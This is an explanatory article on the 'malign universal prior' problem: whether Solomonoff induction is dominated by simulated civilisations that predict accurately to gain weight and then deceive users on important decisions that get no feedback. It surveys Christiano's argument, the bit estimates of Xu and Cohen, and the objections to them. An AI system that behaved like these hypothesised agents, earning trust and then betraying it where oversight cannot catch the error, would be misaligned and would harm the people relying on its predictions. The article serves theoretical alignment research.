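# Benign induction: is the universal prior dominated by malign hypotheses?

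## The universal prior and the problem of benign induction

The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, is a probability distribution over sequences of data. It weights every computer program that could have produced a sequence, halving the weight with each extra bit of length. Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed it in 1964 as a general method of inductive inference, or reasoning from the observed to the unobserved. Prediction with this prior is called Solomonoff induction. No computer can carry it out exactly, but its theoretical guarantees are strong enough that Solomonoff later called it a kind of "gold standard" for induction systems.

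Benign induction is an open problem about predictors of this kind. Some programs in the sum simulate whole worlds, and some of those worlds may have inhabitants with aims of their own. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that such inhabitants could hold much of the prior's weight by predicting well, and then use it to mislead whoever relies on the predictions. A predictor without this fault would be benign. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) includes benign induction in a list of open problems, as part of its survey of what is missing from the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on.

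### From programs to predictions

Let the data be a growing string of bits, such as the stream that a digital camera writes to disk. Fix a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealised computer that can run any program, and write $\ell(p)$ for the length of a program $p$ in bits. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give the universal prior of a finite string $x$ as

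$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The star stands for any continuation, so the sum runs over all programs whose output begins with $x$. It counts only minimal programs, which no longer output $x$ if bits are removed from the end. Otherwise, it would count the same program many times with different padding. If we choose each bit of a program by tossing a fair coin and run the result on $U$, a particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, and $M(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$.

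To predict, one conditions on the data seen so far. After $x$, the probability that the next bit is $b$ is

$$M(b\mid x)=\frac{M(xb)}{M(x)}$$

Programs that contradict the data drop out, and the survivors keep their relative weights. This filtering is all the learning there is. Each program in the sum is a hypothesis about where the data come from. (Strictly speaking $M$ is only a "semimeasure": $M(x0)$ and $M(x1)$ can add up to less than $M(x)$, because some programs print $x$ and then nothing more.)

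Suppose only two programs fit the data so far, one of 100 bits and one of 110. Their weights are $2^{-100}$ and $2^{-110}$, a ratio of $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1. As long as both programs keep predicting correctly, this ratio stays the same, however much data arrives. When they disagree about the next bit, the mixture gives the shorter program's prediction a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9 per cent. If that prediction is wrong, the shorter program's weight falls to zero and the longer program gets all the weight.

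So hypotheses with the same perfect record differ in weight only by their length. The number of programs that make a forecast also matters, because their weights add. A group of 1,024 different 110-bit programs that make the same forecast counts for as much as a single 100-bit program. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* points out that a source of data can therefore have a high weight because it has a great many long descriptions, even if it has no short one.

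### What the error bound guarantees

The same distribution has another form, as a mixture over probabilistic sources. Write $K(\mu)$ for the Kolmogorov complexity of a source $\mu$, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Up to a constant factor, $M(x)$ equals the sum of $2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$ over all the sources in a very wide class, which includes every computable one. A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, and this gives the dominance inequality: for every computable source $\mu$ and every string $x$,

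$$M(x)\ \ge\ c\cdot 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

where the constant $c$ depends on neither $x$ nor $\mu$.

Nearly all the good properties of Solomonoff induction follow from this inequality. A predictor's log loss on a sequence is the sum, over its bits, of minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to each bit. If we take logarithms of the inequality, we find that the total log loss of $M$ exceeds that of $\mu$ by at most $K(\mu)$ bits plus a constant. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, derives a bound of this form for Bayesian mixtures in general and stresses that it holds on every sequence, not just on average.

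Solomonoff's own theorem concerns squared error. If a computable $\mu$ really generates the data, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{b\in\{0,1\}}\big(M(b\mid x_{<t})-\mu(b\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\ \le\ K(\mu)\ln 2+O(1)$$

Here $x_{<t}$ denotes the bits before time $t$. The left side is the expected squared difference between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones, summed over infinitely many time steps. Since the sum is finite, the difference must shrink to zero, and it shrinks sooner when the true source is simple.

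The bound means that the predictor makes few errors in total. Take a deterministic source with a 1,000-bit program. Each time $M$ gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, it incurs at least one bit of log loss, so this can happen about 1,000 times at most, however long the data run. But the bound does not determine when these errors occur. They may all come early, as one would expect, or one may come after a trillion correct predictions. Rathmanner and Hutter write that the total bounds "say nothing about the nth prediction itself". How much this gap helps Christiano's argument is disputed.

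A weaker result covers single predictions. For a computable deterministic sequence, Rathmanner and Hutter bound the probability of error at step $n$ by $C\cdot 2^{-K(n)}$, where $K(n)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $n$, and $C$ depends on the complexity of the sequence but not on $n$. A matching lower bound has the odd consequence that, after a run of $n$ ones, the predictor puts more probability on a zero when $n$ is a simple number, such as $2^{20}$, than when $n$ is a patternless number of about the same size. This happens because a program with an exception at step $n$ must encode $n$, and simple numbers have shorter descriptions. For a complicated source, $C$ is so large that the upper bound gives very little assurance.

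### Limits of the guarantee

The universal prior is uncomputable, as is any predictor that learns every computable sequence. Sterkenburg gives a proof that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities for the next bit at each step, then appending a bit to which it gave one half or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, and the predictor never does better than guessing on it. Hence no computable predictor learns every computable sequence. Solomonoff induction does, so it cannot be computable. We can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running more programs for longer. The next-bit probabilities are harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two such quantities. Their approximations eventually converge, but a later one may be worse than an earlier one, and there is no general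 way to tell how close they are to the true value.

The prior also depends on the choice of universal machine. Any such machine can emulate any other, so switching machines lengthens the shortest program for a source by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that Solomonoff induction succeeds asymptotically even for terrible choices of machine. In the short run, however, the constant can matter a lot. On a contrived machine, the program for "ten zeros, then ones forever" is shorter than the program for "zeros forever", and after ten zeros the predictor expects a one. Sterkenburg points out that the ratio between the probabilities two machines assign to a single given sequence can be anything. A claim about which programs hold most of the weight is therefore a claim about a particular machine, or about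 a class of reasonable machines that still has to be defined.

Defenders of Solomonoff induction have a reply to each of these complaints, but the two replies can't be used together. They say that the effect of the choice of machine disappears as data accumulate, and that uncomputability matters less if one can approximate. By Putnam's argument, however, every computable approximation fails on some computable sequence, and different approximations fail on different ones. Two approximations may therefore never agree, even on data from a computable source, so anyone who relies on approximations loses the convergence that was supposed to make the choice of machine harmless.

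Sterkenburg draws a sceptical conclusion about the universal prior in a chapter dated March 2026. He starts from what he calls the Bayesian establishment view, that every prior embodies restrictive assumptions and in that sense none is universal. He accepts that Solomonoff's uncomputable mixture, an apparent counterexample, converges on every computable source, but he concludes that the establishment view still holds for any learner one could build. This is an objection to using the universal prior as a method or as a guide to building one. It doesn't settle what the ideal object is like, which is the subject of the problem of benign induction. Demski and Garrabrant defend such idealisations as a way to understand a phenomenon that may recur in systems one can run.

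The squared-error bound also assumes that the true source is among the hypotheses, a condition that statisticians call realizability. If nature is not computable, this condition fails. The log-loss guarantee relative to every computable predictor still holds, because it needs no assumption about the source. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that without realizability, beliefs may oscillate forever, probabilities may be badly calibrated, and estimates of hidden variables may be poor. They regard the possible uncomputability of nature as only an illustration. They worry more that the theory puts the predictor outside a world much smaller than itself, whereas a physical predictor is inside a world too large for it to model in full. The problem of learning a model of a world that includes oneself is called naturalized induction.

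### Bridge rules and output channels

A program that simulates our physics can predict the bits from a particular sensor only if it also contains instructions for finding that sensor in the simulated universe and reading it. Such a hypothesis combines a model of the world with a bridge rule that links the model to the predictor's own observations. The rule a program uses to read a string of bits out of the world it simulates is its output channel. For the intended hypothesis, which models the real source of the data, the output channel reads the actual camera.

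Hutter (2009) formalizes this in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*. A complete theory is a pair of programs $(q,s)$, where $q$ generates the universe and $s$ extracts the observations from it. Among the theories that fit the data, the preferred one has the smallest combined length. To see why the length of $s$ must count, consider a very short program that writes the natural numbers in binary one after another: 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. Its output contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe up to any date. But the program is useless for prediction, because specifying where the record lies in the output takes about as many bits as the record itself.

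Hutter's figures suggest that the bridge rule for our own case is short. If all the stars that have ever existed are sorted by date of birth, an index of about 75 bits picks out the Sun. Three more bits select the Earth among eight planets, and 33 select one person among seven billion, for a total of 111. He guesses that a program for known physics would take some 20,000 bytes if written naively and perhaps a tenth of that at its shortest, or about 16,000 bits. On these numbers, specifying the observer's location takes less than one per cent of the combined length.

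However, the comparison leaves out much of what the program must do. An index into a list of stars is short only if the program already has the list, and a raw simulation of physics contains field values, not stars or people. The program must identify a star in those values, then a planet, then a camera, and convert the charges on the camera's chip into bits in the right order and format. Using coordinates in space and time would avoid the lists, and Hutter says this would add more to the program's length, but still very little. The program would still have to follow the camera as the Earth moves and decode what it records. Hutter assigns these tasks to $s$ as well, but his count doesn't include the observer's powers of perception.

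So the bridge rule may make up most of the intended hypothesis, if recognising and reading a camera takes more code than the laws of physics. That could happen because the recognition is intricate, or because the true laws are far shorter than Hutter's rule-of-thumb guess. Nobody has written either program, and his numbers, taken alone, suggest that the laws take more code. Either way, every bit of the rule halves the weight of the hypothesis. The definition of $M$ also does not favour the camera as an output channel. A program may simulate some other universe and read its bits from any place that is easy to specify, and it remains a candidate as long as those bits match the data.

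### The problem as "Embedded Agency" states it

Demski and Garrabrant, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divide their survey into decision theory, world-models, delegation to successors, and what they call subsystem alignment. The section on subsystem alignment starts from the fact that a physical agent is made of parts, so there could be "adversaries not just in the external environment, but inside the agent ...". The task is to keep the parts from working against each other. Benign induction is the first problem listed under this task, followed by benign optimization, transparency and mesa-optimizers (optimizers that arise from some other search). The text first appeared as a blog post, *Subsystem Alignment*, on 6 November 2018.

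The 2019 paper raises a general worry about search, with induction as a special case, though it never explains the phrase "benign induction" or cites Christiano's post on the universal prior. A search over a space rich enough to contain agents may select an agent. That agent's aims may differ from the searcher's, but it has a reason to make them appear to match. The universal prior sums over all programs, which is about as rich a space as possible.

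A toy problem in the same part of the paper shows the limits of testing. Suppose someone needs a program that only ever prints 1, a single 0 would be catastrophic, and nobody can read the code. Some programs of length $L$ print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. The longest such delay is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function of $L$. So in the worst case, no testing time computable from $L$ is long enough to justify trusting the program. Averaging over all programs of length $L$ does not help, because the longest delay divided by an exponential still outgrows every computable function.

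Demski and Garrabrant apply this example to models produced by machine learning, but the universal prior contains the same programs, and each keeps its full relative weight until it prints the 0. They add that low average loss is the wrong standard when some outputs matter far more than others, because an adversary can make its one error where it does the most damage.

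## Christiano's argument and the estimates behind it, 2016 to 2020

Christiano compares two ways to generate the same data. One is the intended hypothesis, which simulates our physics and uses a bridge rule to find the camera. The other simulates a simpler universe whose inhabitants decide, for reasons of their own, to reproduce what the camera records. Christiano thinks that whenever someone uses the universal prior for an important decision, hypotheses of the second kind probably outweigh everything else in it. People have restated and disputed the claim ever since. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, lists ten posts on it and its variants from 2018 to 2025.

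Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) uses an invented programming language, python^10, to explain how the shortest program that outputs a camera's data could work by simulating another universe. Python^10 has the same rules as Python, except that every letter and digit outside quotation marks must appear ten times in a row. This would make a long program far longer, but Python's exec command runs quoted text as code. So one can write exec with each letter repeated ten times, then put an ordinary Python program in quotation marks after it. For almost any task, this is the shortest python^10 program. If python^10 had a security feature that Python lacked, the shortest programs would lose it, because nearly all of them would use exec to run Python code.

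Xu then lists four programs that predict what a person will type next. The first simulates the person's surroundings, the second the whole Earth, the third the whole universe, and the fourth a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. Simulating the whole universe may take less code than simulating the Earth alone, because the universe's initial conditions are simpler and the universal prior ignores running time. But the program must still pick out one person's typing, and doing so is likely to be complicated. If the other universe is simple enough, going through it could shorten the program, as using exec does. The analogy shows only that a detour can be shorter. We know that exec is short because it is built into the language, but the length of the detour through another universe is in dispute.

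### From a simple universe to a distorted prediction

In Christiano's example, someone builds a camera for an AI system, conditions the universal prior on the camera's bits, and uses the predictions to make economically significant decisions. The natural description of these bits includes both the physics and the bridge rule. Christiano expects this description to be much shorter than existing compression programs, but long enough that an even shorter one could exist.

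The rival program must first specify a universe. Christiano expects that Turing machines with only two to four states can probably implement a physics rich enough for life. A four-state machine with two symbols has eight instructions of four bits each, so its whole table would fit in 32 bits. Nobody has produced a machine this small that contains life. If such a universe runs for long enough, consequentialists (agents that act to satisfy their preferences) will probably appear somewhere and spread until they control most of it. The program also needs an output channel. In a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state by a fixed rule, the channel might be one cell read at a fixed interval.

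The inhabitants get no signal about where this channel is. Christiano supposes that a civilisation with a complete physics would notice that its universe has a very short description, and would infer that its own behaviour contributes to the universal prior. It could then work out the simplest ways to extract bits from such a universe and take control of the places where those bits would be read. In an automaton that began with a single live cell, the position of that cell would be an obvious candidate. The agents can write to many candidate channels at once, and where two conflict they can choose between them at random, in proportion to their probabilities. They would have to give up only a few regions of their universe.

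Most civilisations might not try to influence the prior. Christiano counts this as a small penalty. If one in 1,000 tries, the weight of those that do is lower by a factor of 1,000, or about 10 bits.

The agents must then decide what to write. They search the universes they care about for places where someone relies on the universal prior for an important decision. They pick one at random, favoring places that matter more and users whose version of the prior gives more weight to the agents' own universe. They then output their best prediction of the data observed there, which probably involves simulating the place. Christiano calls this "getting our foot in the door", in a passage that nostalgebraist (2024) quotes in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*.

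Christiano expects most of the agents to have an agenda and at some point to output a false continuation that serves it, though some might predict honestly for ever. Once the real data contradict a program, it drops out of the mixture and its agents lose their weight. In a comment under Xu's essay, he gives two conditions under which the danger is real. The user must face important decisions on which they get no feedback, and the agents must be able to recognise those decisions. The agents can then distort only those predictions and never be caught. Late feedback may be almost as bad as none. In an example from *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* (2017), people ask a predictor what someone in a sealed room will say after a year of thought. If they act on the prediction at once, the real answer arrives a year too late to help.

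### The anthropic update

So far the agents have no obvious advantage over other complicated ways of producing the camera's data. Christiano argues that they do have one, using two distributions. He writes $p$ for the universal prior (the $M$ of the earlier formulas) and $q$ for the distribution of all the sequences that people anywhere feed into systems that use $p$ for important decisions, weighted by how important the decisions are.

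Suppose that agents who output samples from $q$ make up a part of $p$ with initial weight $w$. After the data $x$, their share of the surviving weight is $w\,q(x)/p(x)$. If we average its logarithm over sequences drawn from $q$, we get

$$\mathbf{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log_2\frac{w\,q(x)}{p(x)}\right]=\log_2 w+D(q\,\|\,p)\ \ge\ \log_2 w$$

Here $D(q\,\|\,p)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of bits by which $q$ predicts better than $p$ on data drawn from $q$. It is never negative, because no distribution has a better expected log score on such data than $q$. So the logarithm of the agents' share does not fall on average across all the places where someone uses $p$ for an important decision, and it rises unless $p$ already predicts as well as $q$. The share can still fall on a particular stream.

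This gain is the anthropic update. The agents condition on the fact that someone is feeding the string to a Solomonoff inductor with a particular prior. *Some problems with making induction benign* points out that Solomonoff induction cannot do this on its own. It weights programs only by their length, so a stream used to make an important decision starts with no advantage over one that nobody will ever look at.

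A simplified calculation gives the size of the effect. Let the intended hypothesis for our camera have weight $2^{-I}$, and let $Z$ be the total weight of the intended hypotheses for all important streams in all universes. If the agents choose among these streams in proportion to their weight, they choose ours with probability $2^{-I}/Z$. Their weight on our data, relative to that of the intended hypothesis, is

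$$\frac{w\cdot 2^{-I}/Z}{2^{-I}}=\frac{w}{Z}$$

The length $I$ cancels, so the agents are ahead if $w$ is larger than $Z$, however long our physics and our bridge rule are. For instance, if $w$ is one in a billion and $Z$ is one in a trillion, they lead by 1,000 to 1 on every important stream. Christiano made nearly the same comparison in a later exchange, saying that if a random draw from the prior is more likely to yield a channel that consequentialists control than an important prediction problem, the consequentialists control every important prediction.

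For $w$, Christiano finds it plausible that the agents' weight exceeds one in a million or one in a billion (20 to 30 bits), considering only cases where $p$ does anything interesting. He calls this weight absurdly high. The estimate rests on his view that a few tens of bits are enough to specify a universe, its life and an output channel, so it is no more reliable than his guess about very small Turing machines.

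If this part of the prior is so simple, any competitor must be about as simple, and it must make the anthropic update too. One candidate is a program without agents that samples directly from the universal prior, conditioned on the sequence being used for an important decision. It would predict as well as the agents do and would never start making malign predictions. Christiano answers that such a program has to contain a description of $p$, and that in a simple language, an interpreter for that language takes far more code than the simplest rich universe. The agents can work out $p$ by thinking, which adds nothing to the length of their program.

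### Mikulik's premise and conclusion

In July 2018 Vlad Mikulik reduced the argument to one premise and one conclusion:

- *Premise:* some strings have an intended source that takes more bits to specify than a program simulating a reasoner who chooses to predict them.
- *Conclusion:* most of the prior probability of those strings comes from the program with the reasoner in it.

In this version the reasoner need not have evolved. Suppose a string $S$ matters a great deal to some civilisation, and a string $S'$ begins the same way but continues differently. If the natural description of $S'$ is long, a program of the same length can contain a reasoner and its goals. The prior does not penalise running time, so the reasoner can search through enormous numbers of civilisations, find the one that is about to act on a prediction of $S$, and promote $S'$ instead. Christiano's evolved civilisations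 are one way to show that such reasoners exist and have short descriptions.

A commenter objected that if an agent wants to mislead people about $S$, its program must specify $S$ as the target as well as the agent itself, so it would always be longer than a program that only specifies $S$. Christiano replied that the program doesn't have to specify $S$, because the agent can sample from the strings it wants to influence. If one string in a quadrillion is worth influencing, this saves about 50 bits compared with picking $S$ out from all strings. This saving is the $1/Z$ in the calculation above.

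Mikulik claimed less than Christiano. He thought the effect was plausibly real for some strings, but not that consequentialists quite dominate the prior. He also accepted that some reasoners would promote the true continuation $S$, which makes the balance between $S$ and $S'$ unclear. The conclusion therefore concerns who controls the prediction, which might still be correct if such reasoners control it. He doubted their motive too, since reasoners who believe that nobody will ever act on the true universal prior have little reason to devote resources to it.

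### How many bits the agents need

Xu's essay attempts an actual count, using Conway's Game of Life as the universe. The Game of Life is a cellular automaton with very simple rules and very complex behaviour.

| Quantity | Estimate by Xu | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Game of Life | 4 to 6 bytes | Shortest program that hobbyists have written |
| Starting pattern that leads to intelligent life | 8 bytes | Guess that an 8-by-8 square is enough |
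| Output channel | 2 bytes | Guess: one cell, read at long intervals |
| Universe of consequentialists | About 16 bytes (range 10 to 1,000) | Sum of the above, with a wide margin |
| Share of universes that use a suitable universal machine | One in a million to one in a billion | Guess |
| Share of decisions that are important | One in 1,000 | Guess, meant to be conservative |
| Information in the data one conditions on | At least a million bytes | Guess |

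Only the first row is based on something people have built. Programs for the Game of Life range from 6 to 96 bytes depending on the language, and Xu takes the shortest because the agents can concentrate on users whose machine gives the agents' universe a short program. The same reasoning applies to the row on universal machines. The choice of machine is arbitrary, as the previous section explained, and the agents gain by ignoring every user whose choice doesn't suit them. In January 2020 a LessWrong author writing as interstice named this gain the lexical update.

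Xu's figure for the starting pattern is the weakest. Xu supports it with a ten-cell pattern that grows forever and a twelve-cell pattern that copies itself in HighLife, a variant of the game with different rules. Endless growth and copying are far from intelligence, and nobody knows of a pattern of any size that evolves intelligence. An 8-by-8 square allows $2^{64}$ patterns, or about 18 billion billion. If the smallest suitable seed needed a 100-by-100 square, a plain listing of its cells would take 1,250 bytes, which is above the top of Xu's range.

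Sixteen bytes are 128 bits, which gives the agents an initial weight of about one in $3\times10^{38}$. Christiano's one in a billion corresponds to less than four bytes. The factors for machine choice and importance together offset only 30 to 40 of the 128 bits. On Xu's numbers, most of the agents' advantage has to come from how rarely anyone uses the universal prior.

The last row is meant to cover this. Many programs simulate no universe, many universes have no observers, and few observers ever make an important decision with a particular version of the universal prior. Xu guesses that the data revealing all this contain at least a megabyte of information. He infers that every surviving program is at least a million bytes long, so a universe of consequentialists would use only a tiny part of that length. He admits to "some cart-horse issues here". The inference holds only if the data can't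 be compressed. A short program can print a megabyte of orderly data, and Hutter guessed that all of known physics would take about 2,000 bytes.

However, the argument does not need the megabyte, and it depends little on the 8-by-8 square. Christiano pointed out in the discussion of Mikulik's post that the intended hypothesis also has to specify a universe that can support life. In the calculation above, anything that makes such a universe harder to specify therefore lowers $Z$ along with $w$, since everyone who uses the universal prior for a decision lives in one too. The hypotheses still differ in what they must point to. A malign hypothesis must point to a place that agents would take over, and must allow for the chance that they never try. The intended hypotheses must point, from outside, to data streams on which important decisions depend. Christiano considers the first much easier,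 because the agents can go to whichever place is simplest to point to, whereas the people who installed the camera did not consider how a program might find it.

Neither Christiano nor Xu calculated this difference. A reviewer of Xu's essay asked for at least an attempt to estimate how many universes full of consequentialists there are among programs below a given length, and how many people make decisions with the universal prior.

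### Early objections

One objection is that a program that predicts the first $N$ bits correctly and then turns malign seems to need more code than one that stays correct, so the program that stays correct should always have more weight. The earlier result about runs of ones follows the same logic. Xu replies that the malign behaviour isn't written into the program. The code contains a physics and an output channel, and the agents who arise in that physics form the plan and work out for themselves when to act on it. Removing the deceit from such a universe would take extra code. This answers the objection about length. The malign hypothesis still loses some weight because only some civilisations would form such a plan, but Christiano estimates that loss at about 10 bits.

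Another objection is that if many civilisations with different preferences try to influence the same decision, their efforts should cancel out on average. Foreseeing this, they might not try at all. Xu first answers that weight falls exponentially with description length, so a single simple universe may hold most of the influence over a given decision under a given version of the prior. A universe whose description is 20 bits shorter than its nearest rival's has about a million times the weight. Because nobody knows how large the gaps are, Xu adds a second answer that applies even if the civilisations have equal weight. A hundred civilisations could each act with a probability of 1 per cent, and so each expect a hundredth of the gains. They might also form coalitions through acausal trade, a kind of bargaining between parties who cannot communicate but can predict one another's choices. Both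 arrangements require the civilisations to predict one another to a degree that Xu assumes but does not demonstrate.

The third objection is that the simplest output channels lie beyond the agents' control. The simplest way to read a cell in the Game of Life is to start at time zero, long before anyone is alive to influence it. Likewise, most of our own universe is outside the region that humanity could ever affect. Xu answers with Christiano's point that the intended hypothesis must also start late. To predict what someone types today, a program must skip billions of years of history. Malign hypotheses only have to be simple compared with other programs that predict equally well, and all of those start late. A late start can also be simple to specify, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. The agents can use any date after they have taken control, whereas the intended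 hypothesis must specify the moment when the camera begins to record.

A channel might also be too fast for the agents, for example if the program reads the cell at every tick of the automaton's clock. They could compute the whole message in advance and broadcast it later, but the physics of their universe may not allow anyone to set a cell at will on every tick. Xu says they would then use the simplest channel they can control. That channel may have a longer description, which would reduce their weight in the prior.

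## Objections to the argument and the replies, 2018 to 2026

In June 2018, two years before Xu's essay, a LessWrong user writing as X4vier objected that the simplest output channels start too early for agents to use. Christiano answered that the agents can use whichever channel is least awkward, which only has to be less awkward than the camera. X4vier accepted this. Christiano conceded that an exact simulation of our history might predict much better than an approximate one and require more computation than the agents could perform, in which case the universal prior, conditioned on real data, could be benign. But he thought that agents in very large universes could probably run such a simulation.

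### The write-only output tape

The AI researcher Michael Cohen made the most detailed objection, in 2021. He models a hypothesis as a Turing machine that reads random bits from an input tape, computes on several work tapes, and prints its predictions on a write-only output tape. Any agents live on the work tapes, so they can't observe what the machine prints, or whether it has printed anything. They can't work this out from their own physics either, because the instructions for printing are independent of the instructions that run their world. For every machine that prints a 1 in some situation, there is an equally likely machine, with the same world inside it, that prints a 0.

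Cohen concludes that agents who took over a simple-looking spot would have no reason to expect any effect on the output, and that they should even avoid such spots. He argues that if a simple region produced the output, a simpler machine could have printed the same bits without the rest of the universe. So a machine with a lot of weight probably prints something about the complicated parts of its world, which the agents can't easily rearrange. Their only evidence is that they exist. If they exist because someone is running their machine to predict data, its output must have matched the data so far. In that case, Cohen writes, a deliberate false prediction "would be suicide", so the safest course is to change nothing.

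Christiano replied with a story in which our distant descendants discover that their physics is a Turing machine with 22 states. They have simulated enough other civilisations to know that perhaps one in a million uses Turing machines to define a universal prior, and they set aside a tiny share of their resources to influence those that do. They can't learn which rule reads their world, so they write their message in many places at once, such as star-sized clumps of matter, very energetic photons, or vast numbers of cameras, and never find out whether any of it worked. A false prediction can't switch them off, because nobody is running their machine and the person who uses the prior only reasons about what it contains. They also aim at rules that start reading late, as the rule for a camera must.

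Christiano doesn't consider the symmetry between 0 and 1 a problem, because it halves both the agents' chance of guessing the rule and the weight of the intended hypothesis, so the ratio stays the same. A wrong guess doesn't push the prediction the wrong way either. If a rule swaps the 0s and 1s in the agents' message, the whole string is inverted, so it contradicts the data at once and drops out of the mixture.

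Cohen then put his point in terms of information theory. Suppose the machine has 80 output instructions, each with three equally likely settings, and the agents can't observe anything that distinguishes the $3^{80}$ combinations. However intelligent they are, they lose at least 127 bits on average by guessing the full rule. Christiano accepted the mathematics but did not see how it weakened his argument, because a camera is also only one of the things that a random output rule might read, and an unlikely one. If physics were the Game of Life, the camera's data would be the magnetisation of part of a hard drive moving across the grid, and a program would need a lot of code to follow and decode it. The agents, by contrast, can build whatever pattern takes the least code to find. He granted that the camera comes earlier in history, in a world with less going on, but considered this its only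 advantage and a small one.

Christiano and Cohen also disagreed about whether the agents' behaviour is rational. In several places Christiano has the agents randomise, either over which channel to target or over whether to try at all. Cohen objected that an agent offered a choice between a guaranteed reward of 0.9 and an even gamble between 0 and 1 does not toss a coin and then act as if it knew how the gamble would turn out. Each such step replaces the agents' reasoning with luck, which has to be counted in bits. Christiano answered that influence isn't proportional to weight. If the agents outweigh the intended hypothesis by 1,000 to 1, they hold 99.9 per cent of the posterior. If they act in only half of all cases, they still lead by 500 to 1 and hold 99.8 per cent, with half the effort. He acknowledged that this might not work if other agents compete for the same prediction.

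### Cohen's estimates in bits

Cohen argued that the agents' program should be compared with a program that samples from the important data streams without agents, rather than with the intended hypothesis about our camera. The agents spread their effort over many streams, so their program needs extra bits to single out our camera. The agent-free program needs the same bits, so they cancel. The comparison then depends on whether it takes fewer bits to obtain agents who carry out the anthropic update or to program the update directly. Christiano had dismissed the direct program as too long. If it is in fact much shorter than the agents' program, the prior is benign even where the intended hypothesis has less weight than the agents' program.

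Cohen gave point estimates, each with a range that he thought had a 50% chance of containing his answer after he had spent an hour working on it.

| What the program must contain | Cohen's estimate (bits) | Range | Christiano's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10 to 50 | Merge with the next two rows into one search |
| Output has not yet begun | 18 | 10 to 30 | As above |
| Agents guess the channel correctly | 40, later 25 | 18 to 150, later 15 to 60 | As above |
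| Agents decide to imitate important streams | 15 | 8 to 35 | Merge with the next row; 20 bits is surprisingly high |
| Agents decide to betray | 5 | 1 to 12 | As above |
| **Total with agents** | **96, later 81** | | |
| **Direct program for the anthropic update** | **30** | 18 to 100 | A simpler search exists for something agents can build |

The direct program is 66 bits shorter on Cohen's original estimates, which gives it odds of $2^{66}$ (about $7\times10^{19}$) to 1. Cohen lowered his estimate for the channel after Christiano asked whether he meant the simplest channel that an advanced civilisation could control. This reduced the gap to 51 bits, or odds of about $2\times10^{15}$ to 1. The ranges are wide enough to reverse the result if some estimates are at the low end and others at the high end, but Cohen expected his errors to be correlated. The direct program is still 26 bits shorter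 if every estimate is at the low end of its range, and 87 bits shorter if every estimate is at the high end.

Christiano mainly objects that the two totals describe different kinds of program. The direct program scans many possible worlds for important predictions. A program with agents in it could also scan many worlds, looking for a pattern that agents built to be found. That single search would replace the first three rows. Christiano thinks it "extremely likely" that such a pattern is easier to specify than an important prediction, because the agents can build whatever is easiest to search for.

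He also questioned the 20 bits assigned to the two decisions, which imply that only one civilisation in a million both tries to influence the prior and then betrays its users. He called this low but "not totally indefensible". A search for deliberate signals would also avoid most of the bits assigned to the decision to imitate, since it finds only civilisations that have chosen to send signals. Cohen assigned 5 bits to betrayal because he believes that 31 in 32 civilisations that try to control their output do so to survive, and would therefore keep predicting correctly.

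Cohen agreed that the single search would save many bits, but said that the program must also specify which signal takes precedence when it finds several, and how to turn a physical object into bits. He tentatively guessed that the search for signals and the search for important predictions differ in length by at most 8 to 15 bits.

That leaves a much smaller gap. If the search for signals is 15 bits shorter and the two decisions still take 20 bits, the direct program is favoured by 5 bits, or 32 to 1. If the decisions take only 10 bits, in line with Christiano's earlier guess that one civilisation in 1,000 might try, the agents are favoured by the same margin. Nobody has written either search program, and estimates of this kind can easily be off by 10 bits, so the exchange doesn't settle which is favoured. But Christiano's conclusion now depends on how two very short programs compare, and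 no longer on the length of our own physics.

Christiano called the quantitative question "a blow-out" in the agents' favour but was less sure about their motives. Because the user of the prior is only reasoning about the agents, they have a reason to act only if their choice is suitably correlated with what the user concludes about them. If few agents reason this way, their weight falls, and if none do, "the whole argument breaks down".

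### Feedback and the error bound

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, reviewed Xu's essay for LessWrong's retrospective on the posts of 2020. He argues from the error bound, which holds in every computable world, that agents who distort predictions at all can't keep their influence in the long run. He thinks this is true even if they come from a simple universe or specialise in worlds like ours.

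The guarantee does not cover worlds that depend on what the predictor outputs. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so a world that contains it and reacts to it is also uncomputable. Wentworth's examples include self-fulfilling predictions and an adversary who copies the predictor and always brings about the opposite of what the copy expects. He infers that the prior is malign only in certain environments, where induction already fails for other reasons. He therefore expects that a good theory of predictors that are part of the world they predict would remove the problem without special work on malign hypotheses.

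Christiano gave his two conditions in reply to this review: there are important decisions without timely feedback, and agents can recognise those decisions. If both hold, the world need not react to the predictor. He also doubted that a better theory of embedded predictors would help. The problem looked identical to him with a reflective oracle, a device that can answer questions about programs that consult it. Someone in a computable universe who only estimates features of the universal prior by mathematical reasoning could also have the same problem.

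Wentworth thought feedback was a better framing of the problem than his own, but he treated feedback as a matter of information. If people can tell which answer is right in every class of decision that an agent could recognise, they can put examples in the training data and remove the malign hypotheses before asking for any real prediction. Christiano replied that they must also find the relevant inputs, since a system can answer correctly on everything its users thought to include and still fail disastrously on the first input they left out. Christiano's reply is stronger because the bound limits only the total error, and a single well-timed error can fit within it. He nevertheless thought the malignness of the universal prior was unlikely to matter much in realistic cases, because a predictor that contains agents much more capable than itself uses its resources poorly, and people have other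 reasons to avoid building one.

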